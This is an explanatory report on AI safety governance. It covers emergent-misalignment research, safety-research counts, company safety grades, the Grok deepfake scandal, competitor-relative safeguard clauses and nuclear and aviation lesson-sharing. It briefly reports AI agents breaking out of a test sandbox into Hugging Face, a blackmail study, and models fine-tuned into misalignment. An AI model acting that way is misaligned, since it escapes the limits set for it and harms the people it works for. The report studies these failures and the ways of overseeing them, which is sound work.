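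Signals may not transfer even between two fine-tuned versions of the same model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, and found that the three versions relied partly on the same internal components. Restoring five components in the finance version to their original behaviour cut misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5%. Li and colleagues got the opposite result with less similar training data. They identified a pattern of activity associated with misalignment in an Olmo model trained on insecure code, then removed that pattern from a copy trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from 4.48% to 15.28%, whereas removing the medical copy's own pattern lowered it to 1.30%.

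In *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026), Reddy, Abbas and colleagues tested across model families whether insecure code can be told apart from secure code by how closely its gradients resemble those of harmful answers. A text's gradient is the adjustment that training on it would make to a model's parameters. If insecure code pushes a model in the same direction as harmful answers, its gradients should resemble theirs more than secure code's gradients do. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher on this resemblance than a randomly chosen secure one, where 0.5 is chance.

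A misaligned Mistral model scored 0.865 using its own harmful answers and nearly as high, 0.832, using those of a misaligned Qwen model. The Qwen model scored 0.604 with its own answers and only 0.247 with Mistral's. At 0.247, the signal is wrong about three times in four, and a developer relying on it would discard mostly secure code. Transfer worked in only one direction, and a developer could not have predicted which one from anything about the two models.

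The signal was also a poor predictor before the insecure-code training, when it scored 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen, both fairly close to chance. It is therefore better suited to tracing a known problem to its source than to screening data for this effect.

Filtering training data for unsafe behavior in general did carry over between models. Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model to score 939,343 ordinary training examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of unsafe answers, then removed the top 20%. Qwen, Llama and Olmo models trained on the rest were all harder to jailbreak. For Llama, the success rate of one attack fell from 38% to 30%. The researchers suggest that the link between insecure code and general malice is more indirect, and so more specific to each model.

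### What another developer should test first

The GPT-4o result gives other developers good reason to check their own fine-tuning, particularly of large models, but they can't use it to predict how much misalignment to expect. A negative result may not carry over from one model to another, even within one company. Developers often try out training data on a small model to save money, and a test on GPT-4o mini would have revealed little of the misalignment that the same dataset caused in GPT-4o.

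The first replication should therefore use the full-size model that the developer intends to release. Training on bad medical advice is a sensible place to start, because it affected all 12 open-weight models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study. If its tests detect nothing after that training, the developer should suspect the tests before concluding that its model is immune. It can then compare its own fine-tuning data with a repaired version that has the same questions, format and answer lengths.

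One run per model is too few to rule out the effect. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, three of the five models affected by insecure code showed a significant effect in only one of two runs. If a model has a 50% chance of showing the effect in any run, the chance of missing it is 50% with one run, 12.5% with three, and about 3% with five.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a public benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy. The benchmark leaves out items about the subject of the training data and checks whether the model has just become less capable. In the paper's tests of eight open-weight models, versions with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways, so a developer whose model matches a published rate may still have a different problem to fix.

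Anyone with enough computing power can run these checks on an open-weight model. On a closed model, outsiders can do only what the company's fine-tuning service permits. That is why Schreiber and Goldstein could not test early stopping on GPT-4o, and why repeating the persona experiment on that model depends on OpenAI.

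## Where safety work is concentrated and what happens outside the leading developers

Universities publish more AI safety papers than companies do, but researchers cite the companies' papers far more often. The companies also hold most of the evidence about how their models behave in use. Safety work therefore looks more concentrated in companies when measured by citations or access to evidence than by number of papers.

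### Counting the research

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with research from six leading American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. The universities accounted for 795 of these and the companies for 383.

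To compare influence, the researchers divided each paper's citations among its authors' institutions, so OpenAI got half of a paper's citations if two of the four authors worked there. By this measure, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any university. Across generative AI research as a whole, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22.

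Citations measure attention, which a paper about a famous product may get for reasons unrelated to safety. The data also omit one of OpenAI's best-known papers, which has about 13,000 citations, so the company's lead is probably larger than the count indicates. Because Strauss and colleagues chose 11 institutions in advance, their figures don't measure those institutions' share of the whole field.

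A broader count from 2026, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers every paper that three major machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019. A language model read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers and classed 2,328 as safety research. The share of accepted papers that were about safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Google DeepMind staff appeared on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51, so the three companies together contributed to at most about 10% of them. Most of the recent growth came from researchers with no link to the safety organisations and funders that the count tracked. Those organisations and funders were linked to five of the nine safety papers in 2019, but to only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available.

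Conference papers leave out much of what companies post on their own websites, including most of the evidence about the July incidents. Only five of the 2,328 papers were mainly about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, as Anthropic did with Hacker-Opus. Nine were mainly about control, the study of how to safely use a model that may be working against its developer. By comparison, 657 were mainly about interpretability, which tries to explain a model's inner workings.

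Counting publications can't show what fraction of a company's effort goes to safety. Finke (2026), in *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, tried to estimate that fraction by having a language model classify the titles of 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety's share seemed to be falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. One reader replied that the count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which would be easy to correct. Another pointed out that the companies publish little of their work on making frontier models more capable, so the total leaves most of that work out.

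Published safety research is fairly widely spread, although a few companies get much of the attention. But each company holds its own unpublished knowledge, such as records of failed training runs, and outsiders can't count it.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares what companies do rather than what they publish in journals. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, and seven outside experts graded each company from A to F in six areas. A company's overall score is the average of its six grades, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0.

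| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Own safety framework | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | D | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | D | No | No |
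| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | D- | No | No |

Three companies are well ahead of the rest on safety, but none of them does well in absolute terms. Three others are failing, one each from the United States, China and France, so the gap doesn't follow national lines.

The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but companies may also score higher partly for being open. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure, and that it has to take official statements as true. Some headings also depend on how a company responded to the institute's own projects, such as whether it answered the survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence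 until there is broad agreement that it can be done safely.

The evidence ends on June 3, 2026, five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The institute had just ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, citing its broad range of evaluations and its use of outside testers. A company can earn that grade by running many tests, even if no one checks whether the tests are safe to run.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) has a narrower scope and covers what companies have promised in writing. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety policy for their most capable models. All twelve described protections for deployed models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections. Eight gave conditions for halting development.

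Such a table records whether a promise exists but not how strong it is. METR lists xAI among the nine companies with thresholds, but the institute's reviewers considered xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding", because xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Readers can also disagree about whether a promise exists. METR counted version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy as having conditions for halting development, while the institute found no commitment to pause in it.

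### Grok and the safeguards xAI left out

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, dropped from fourth place to seventh in the index between the winter of 2025 and the summer of 2026. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. The subjects included children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate for a figure of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children.

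In its risk reports to the European Union, X had already described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area", yet rated its spread on the platform a low risk. European law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Grok was built into the site, but X did not mention it in any of its three annual reports. Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X or a related system, and that the reports should have covered it either way.

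xAI's team responsible for preventing major harms had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by The Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

Two US states, Virginia and Oregon, sued over the images in November 2026. SpaceX is a defendant because it bought xAI in February, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Wired article. The states allege that Grok's makers ignored the industry's safety standards and chose weak safeguards to attract users to a lagging product. They cite safety instructions that told the system to assume good faith and said the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. They also allege that tens of thousands of xAI's reports to the US centre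 for missing and exploited children were so incomplete that the centre could not act on 90% of them. No court has tested these claims yet.

xAI's first response in January was to restrict image generation and editing to paying customers, as HuffPost Greece's *Περιορισμοί στο Grok του Έλον Μασκ μετά τις καταγγελίες* reports. This made users easier to identify but left the function in place. X later said it had stopped Grok from undressing real people in places where such images are illegal, according to 24.KG's *Евросоюз начал расследование из-за раздевающих дипфейков Grok*. Campaigners and victims replied that the function should never have existed. The company evidently could restrict it, and did so only after a public outcry.

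Regulators moved quickly at first. By January 8 the European Commission had ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026, *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*). *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) counted action in at least eight countries by January 26. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, and the Commission both opened formal investigations, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. India warned X that it could lose legal protections, and X responded by blocking about 3,500 items and deleting more than 600 accounts. Malaysia blocked Grok and restored access once X had added safeguards. Of these measures, the Malaysian block has the clearest link to a change in the product, perhaps because it took effect at once and the company could end it by fixing the problem.

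Slower proceedings have had less visible results. In June, Canada's privacy regulator found that Grok had broken the law by enabling deepfakes without people's consent (Mullick, 2026, *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*). That same week, IBTimes UK reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on the platform (*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). The Commission's case was still open in early December, when a separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if regulators don't enforce the old ones.

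xAI resembles Cedar, the invented developer that could have fixed a known fault and had not. More research elsewhere would hardly have helped, and neither would a better channel for warnings. The company needed people with the authority to delay a feature, or an outside body able to make the delay cheaper than the launch.

### Moonshot removes hacking material from its training data

At least one developer outside the leading American group has taken a safety measure without waiting for regulators. Moonshot, a Chinese company that the institute's index does not grade, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous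 model's 33%.

The model's failure rate on the test doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, compared with 57.5 points higher without the removal, so Moonshot lost only about a sixth of the gain. An attacker can also try more than once. If failures were random, a second attempt would raise the success rate from 81% to about 96%. The real improvement would be smaller, because a model that lacks some piece of knowledge will keep failing for the same reason.

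The effect was probably limited because hacking depends heavily on general skill. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find errors in it and run commands can work out many attacks without having studied any. Removing that skill would make the model useless to ordinary programmers. Removing data should work better when the danger comes from specific facts that a model can't easily deduce.

Moonshot had a reason to prefer this safeguard despite its limits. It published the model's weights on November 4, so anyone could then run a copy without Moonshot's filters or monitoring. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers some protection, but a user can often undo it with a little further training. Adding knowledge the model never acquired is harder, because the user has to find the material and train the model on it. Someone with a good collection of hacking examples could still do so,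 and the 81% score suggests that the model would have a strong base to build on.

xAI had more control over its product and used less of it. Because Grok runs on the company's own systems, staff could change what it would do for every user at once. Moonshot had to make its decision before release and accept a weaker product. Both cases concern risks that were already widely known, so a company's position outside the leading three is a poor guide to whether it will act on what it knows.

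### Research that follows a few companies' priorities

The Grok scandal was a failure of filtering and moderation in a product already in use, and leading developers publish little about such failures. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering practices in their dataset. Company research concentrated on alignment and testing models before release. A keyword search for risks in use, such as misinformation, medical advice and persuasion, matched only about 4% of the companies' generative AI papers. After dividing credit among authors, the companies had eight papers on misinformation and six on behavioural problems such as sycophancy and persuasion. None of the six dealt with users becoming addicted to a model or forming a relationship with it.

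Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publish evidence that its product harms people. They also blame a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harms. Neither explanation is complete, because universities devoted only 6% of their papers to the same risks. Academics may be following the companies' lead or lack the data. Keyword searches also miss papers that use other words, and a company can improve its filters without writing a paper about it.

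Lack of data is part of the problem. A developer can study its users' conversations, its internal incident reports and its fine-tuning data. Outside researchers mostly have public access to the model, some old or heavily summarised chat records, and press reports. For example, a university team could have shown that Grok would undress a person in a photograph, but only the company could have counted how often users asked it to.

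Joint research might give academics access to companies' work, but it is uncommon. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) compared the number of AI preprints with both academic and industry authors to the number expected if authors had teamed up at random. The actual number was typically between 23% and 37% of the expected one, or between 33% and 47% after correcting for authors whose employers were initially unknown. Some shortfall is expected because people naturally write with nearby colleagues, but the ratio suggests that relatively few academics gain access by working with company staff.

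Strauss and colleagues propose tiered access to usage records. Approved academics would receive limited samples with personal details protected, auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. They recommend legal protection for companies that take part, because the records could become evidence in a lawsuit. The records would help outsiders find problems that arise when models are used, but outsiders would need the model itself to repeat a training experiment.

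### Companies that use AI without safety staff

A developer's safety lessons can also fail to reach products that other businesses build on its model. Many businesses build these products through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to the developer's computers. Strauss and colleagues warn that such products may lack much of the protection in the developer's own app. The developer typically makes the business responsible for safety, and there is almost no published research on how many businesses add adequate safeguards.

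Suppose a bank uses a model to help decide who gets a loan. The developer may have tested the model for bioweapons advice and hacking, but it doesn't know the bank's customers or lending rules. It also may not monitor how businesses use the model. Strauss and colleagues note that, as of 2025, Anthropic's tool for studying how people used Claude covered the company's own app but not business customers on the API. If the model treats some group of applicants unfairly, the bank is in the best position to notice, as long as it employs someone who knows how to check.

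The EU's AI Act reflects this by giving duties to organisations that use high-risk systems, including human oversight, monitoring and record-keeping. These duties depend on the organisation having somebody competent to carry them out. In a 2025 survey of more than 670 professionals by IAPP, an association for privacy specialists, and the company Credo AI, about 77% of organisations said they were working on AI governance. Roughly half of the people doing that work were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. They may be well placed to write a policy, but when a company is warned that a new model version ignores certain instructions, it needs an engineer who can test its own product.

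Experienced safety staff are scarce, and some safety work can happen only inside a frontier developer, so spreading staff more widely leaves fewer people for that work. A small business needs a named person who receives the developer's warnings and has permission to switch a feature off, but it doesn't need its own interpretability team.

### Clauses that depend on what competitors do

The leading companies' safeguards are also less fixed than their policies might suggest. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six companies considered rivals' models when deciding how much protection their own needed: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though Microsoft's and Amazon's wording was only indirect.

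OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed a similar reduction on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small. If Anthropic made such a reduction, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

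The companies' justification is that a safeguard achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. If a terrorist can already use an unprotected model to plan an attack, blocking the request on a second model of equal ability may not prevent anything. The second company still pays for the safeguard and may lose customers to the less careful one. Google DeepMind similarly argues that some protections are worth much less to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

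Williams and colleagues accept the intuition but argue that it holds only under narrow conditions. The attacker must know about the riskier model and be able to switch to it easily, and the two models must not be more useful together than either is alone. Any of these conditions could fail. For example, an attacker might already be using the famous model and never have heard of the unprotected one.

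The argument is weaker still for harms that grow with the number of users. Suppose a poorly protected model gives disastrous health advice to one user in a million each year. If a small developer with 10 million users releases it, about 10 people are harmed a year. If a large developer with 500 million users then lowers its safeguards to the same level, the total rises to about 510. The large developer's safeguards are therefore just as valuable after the small developer's release as before it. Loss of control is similar, because if two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

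A company also has to know how its rival's model compares with its own. OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated to test each other's models in 2025, and both still found errors in their tests that distorted the comparison. A company judging a rival from public documents would know less, and it would have a financial interest in concluding that the rival's safeguards were worse.

Critics argue that such clauses ratchet risk upward when several companies have them. For example, if four developers each block 99% of dangerous requests and a fifth releases a comparable model that blocks 80%, a rule that requires only staying ahead of the fifth would let the other four fall to 81%. The share of dangerous requests that get through at each of the four would then rise from 1% to 19%. If the fifth developer later improved, the others would not have to return to 99% unless the rule required it.

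OpenAI's further condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, is meant to prevent this, and it would stop a sudden drop if the company applied it strictly. But Williams and colleagues also describe a gradual version, in which each company makes a change small enough to seem harmless. If six companies in turn each raised overall risk by 5%, the total increase would be 34%. Somebody would have to track that total, and none of the six companies is responsible for doing so.

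There is little evidence yet of how often companies would use these clauses, so the ratchet remains a prediction. Changes to the policies themselves are easier to document. According to the institute's 2026 index, Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind, and now commits to delay development in some circumstances, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Google DeepMind first said it "would" put development on hold, then that it "may", and then made no commitment. Meta replaced an instruction to stop at its highest risk level with one to develop with mitigations. One of the institute's reviewers blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had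 a durable replacement.

Anthropic argues in its defence that the danger depends on several developers, and that strong measures by one company regardless of what the others do could be counterproductive. If a careful developer stops, it may leave the frontier to a careless one. This is a serious argument for a pause that all the leading companies accept together, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they could support. But if each company uses it to justify making its own restraint conditional, they can all wait for someone else to go first.

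Open-weight models make such comparisons especially awkward. Microsoft's policy measures a model's added danger against tools that are already available, including open-weight models. After the weights of a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro are released, a company using that standard can count more hacking ability as already available to attackers. A rival that runs its model on its own computers can fix a weak safeguard, which makes the comparison stricter again, but released weights can't be recalled, so the looser comparison stays.

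## How nuclear power and aviation spread lessons between companies

Like AI developers, American nuclear plants and airlines depend on how carefully their competitors behave, and they have for decades. Each industry built a way to share safety lessons between companies only after an accident that an earlier warning might have prevented.

### A warning that stayed with the manufacturer

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve sits on top of the pressurizer, a tank that helps keep the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure not to boil. The reactor was losing water through the open valve, but the level in the pressurizer rose because steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into it. The operators apparently thought this meant the reactor had plenty of water, and they interfered with the emergency pumps. Luckily, the plant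 was running at only 9% of full power, and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both investigated. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), or Kemeny Commission, found that people in three organisations then recognised the danger. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have damaged the fuel, and urged the company to give operators clear instructions. An NRC official pointed out the risk in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed the same problem and sent the results to both the manufacturer and the NRC. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC warned the companies that ran the plants.

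On March 28, 1979, 13 months after the memo, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, and the operators believed it had closed. They cut the flow of emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and much of the core lost its water and was badly damaged. According to the President's Commission, the core would have survived even with the valve open if the operators had not cut the flow of emergency water. Little radiation escaped, but the commission put the cost of the accident at $1 billion to $1.86 billion, or significantly more if the owner could not repair the plant.

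This lesson would have carried over almost perfectly, because the two plants had the same make of reactor, the same fault and the same misleading gauge, but it never reached the second plant. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers.

Sending the warning might not have been enough, though. At Three Mile Island, analysts with no nuclear background screened the reports from other plants. Their summaries could take months to reach the training department, and months more could pass before anyone read them. The department held one two-hour class a year on what had happened elsewhere. The commission complained that the industry lacked "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety problems but did not see them through to a solution.

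### The industry starts inspecting itself

The commission told the industry to set and police its own standards. Two months later, in December 1979, the power companies founded a nonprofit to do this, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the 2011 report of the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which was considering INPO as a model for offshore drilling, describes the institute in detail. At the time of the report, INPO covered 66 sites run by 26 companies.

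INPO inspects each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are staff from other companies' plants who join for that one inspection. The team spends two weeks on the plant's data and two weeks on site, where it also watches crews handle simulated emergencies. The borrowed inspectors take what they learned back to their own plants. INPO posts lessons useful to other plants on a private website, without naming the plant they came from.

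INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathers the 26 chief executives in a private room and reveals all the grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, called the involvement of chief executives "the key to the success of INPO" in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The meeting brings bad news, in front of their peers, to the people who can pay for repairs, whereas the Babcock & Wilcox memo got lost inside a company.

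Poor grades also cost plant owners money. Owners insure their sites against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its customers. The insurer can look at INPO's grades and charges the best sites lower premiums. An owner that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and none had ever tried.

INPO keeps its grades from the public, but it tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems from December 1984, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors but remained dissatisfied with the response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a plan for reopening, an INPO panel criticised it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's peer pressure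 became far more effective once the company could not sell electricity without satisfying its critics.

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by 2010, according to Claims Journal. Automatic emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. These improvements can't all be credited to INPO, because the NRC changed its own rules over the same period. Nuclear operators also have an advantage that AI developers may lack. A plant that avoids breakdowns is safer, and it is more profitable because it runs more of the time. Making an AI model safer, however, can make it less useful to customers, as Anthropic found when it chose between two versions of Mythos 5.

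### "Hostages of each other"

*Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the nuclear industry's transformation, argues that companies let outsiders grade them in front of their peers because they faced a shared threat. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the companies had operated independently. Afterwards they realised that a disaster at the worst-run plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each had a reason to inspect the others and to accept inspection in return.

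From 1975, US law required every nuclear operator to help pay for a major accident at any operator's plant. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that the operators still created no effective body to police themselves until the Three Mile Island accident. Perhaps the obligation was too easy to ignore because they would have to pay only after a disaster, which might never happen.

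A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued Babcock & Wilcox, Trout writes, damaging information about both companies began to come out, and they abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners. The settlement protected the industry's image but kept evidence from outsiders who might have learned from it. INPO's secrecy has a better justification, because plant staff are likely to speak more openly to inspectors who won't publish what they hear. But it also means the public can't check whether a grade is too generous.

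### Davis-Besse fails again

In March 2002 FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. There was no accident, but neither the NRC nor INPO, which had been inspecting American plants for two decades, had caught the damage while it was growing.

This time the warnings had reached the plant, but FirstEnergy concluded that its staff had failed to apply what the industry already knew about boric acid, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Staff knew that the parts would eventually crack and leak, but they expected this to happen at another plant first because theirs was relatively new. An NRC task force found that the plant, the industry and the NRC itself had not adequately reviewed experience from other plants.

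Staff at the regulator, the NRC, wanted Davis-Besse shut for inspection, but the agency shelved the order after FirstEnergy objected and let the reactor run until February 2002, according to NIRS, a group critical of nuclear power. INPO sent the other companies a confidential report, which someone leaked to *The New York Times*. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) recounts that INPO gave the root cause as putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might be doing the same. This is the kind of organisational problem that peer inspection is supposed to be good at catching. Schaefer also mentions a leak-detection system that a dozen European and Canadian plants had used for a decade, but that no American plant had.

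David Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that INPO "has failed repeatedly". INPO's standards are stricter than the NRC's, so INPO has already failed to correct any plant that falls below the legal minimum. As evidence, he listed seven other plants with long shutdowns or recoveries. The list can't show how many plants INPO did correct in time, since those never make the news, and Lochbaum accepted that plants were performing better than in the past. His argument does show that peer pressure, which raises standards at companies that care what their peers think, can fail to improve a stubborn company until a regulator steps in.

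### How pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has a channel for sharing safety lessons that does not depend on companies. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but at the time there was no routine way for the warning to reach TWA's pilots.

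The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else involved in a flight can report an unsafe event to NASA, whose analysts may call them to clarify details. The analysts then return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and remove anything in the text that could identify the reporter. Reports of accidents and crimes don't get this protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities.

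People who file reports also get limited immunity. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported the event within 10 days. The violation must have been accidental, must not have involved a crime or an accident or shown that the person was unfit to fly, and must be the person's first in five years. Pilots who make honest mistakes therefore have a self-interested reason to report them to NASA quickly.

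When a report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing chart or a badly marked runway, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, which may be the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. It also puts the anonymous reports in a public database and sends out a free monthly newsletter, so a lesson from one airline is available to all of them. NASA can't order anyone to act, and because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how often a hazard occurs. The system mainly helps get warnings to the people who need them. If nuclear power had had a similar system, the engineer at Babcock & Wilcox could have sent the warning outside the company.

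### What AI developers have in common with nuclear plants

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on who should pay for AI disasters, treats nuclear power as the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because both could cause catastrophes. Trout applies Rees's argument to AI developers and expects that one company's disaster could bring public anger and strict regulation on all of them. There are also few enough developers for peer pressure to be practical. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in its index, about a third as many as the companies whose chief executives meet at INPO.

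Companies may still neglect safety even when an accident at one would hurt them all. Suppose five developers would share the damage from any AI accident equally, and one of them could spend $10 million on a precaution that lowers the industry's expected losses by $30 million. Its own share of the benefit is only $6 million, so it is $4 million better off skipping the precaution. If all five took it, each would spend $10 million and avoid $30 million in losses. Economists call this a free-rider problem. An insurer could solve it here by charging any developer that skipped the precaution an extra premium of more than $4 million.

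AI accidents may not hurt all developers equally. When Grok undressed people in photographs, regulators mostly went after X and xAI, although the EU also banned such tools in general. Customers who lose faith in one chatbot can switch to another the same day, so a competitor may even gain from a scandal. That gives a developer more reason to avoid its own accidents, but less reason to help a rival avoid one.

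### What AI developers lack

In his 2015 talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, former INPO head James Ellis explained why other industries had found the nuclear industry's self-regulation hard to copy. A single accident had transformed the industry. Nuclear companies also competed little because most served separate regions, used almost identical technology, and had no trade secrets to protect. Ellis was not talking about AI, but frontier AI developers differ from nuclear companies on every point.

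OpenAI's breach in July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own records and OpenAI to promise to work on shared testing practices. Neither step gives outsiders nearly as much access as a two-week visit by a competitor's engineers would. Such visitors could learn commercially valuable methods for training models and take them back to their own company. The oil commission heard the same concern about drilling technology, and oil executives also feared that joint safety work could lead to antitrust claims against them.

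Nuclear inspectors can usually understand what they see at another plant because the equipment resembles their own. An AI engineer visiting a competitor would find training methods harder to judge, since the same data can badly affect one model and hardly affect another. Sandboxes are more alike, and a visiting engineer wouldn't need to see any training data to check whether a test machine can reach the internet. That check would have exposed the fault at Irregular, which four developers missed for months. Peer inspection therefore looks more feasible for test environments than for training. The chemical industry's safety programme, Responsible Care, also suggests that peer pressure can work without identical equipment, since executives of leading firms have pressed others to follow its codes.

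Grading developers would be difficult too. INPO can compare plants on workers' exposure to radiation and the performance of safety systems, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent measures. In the 2026 follow-up to the blackmail study, different developers came out worst on different tests, so a chief executive whose company received a poor grade could reasonably object that another test would have produced a better one.

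Insurers have much less leverage over AI developers than over nuclear plants. Trout found that the AI insurance on sale in 2025 covered only small and medium-sized product failures, and he estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most around $20 billion. He proposes that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they own together. Developers would then have a vote on the board that oversees their competitors' safety. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. A strong objection, which he partly concedes, is that Three Mile Island's operator already had liability insurance when the accident happened. He replies that the insurer was an ordinary one, and that a mutual has more reason to police its members.

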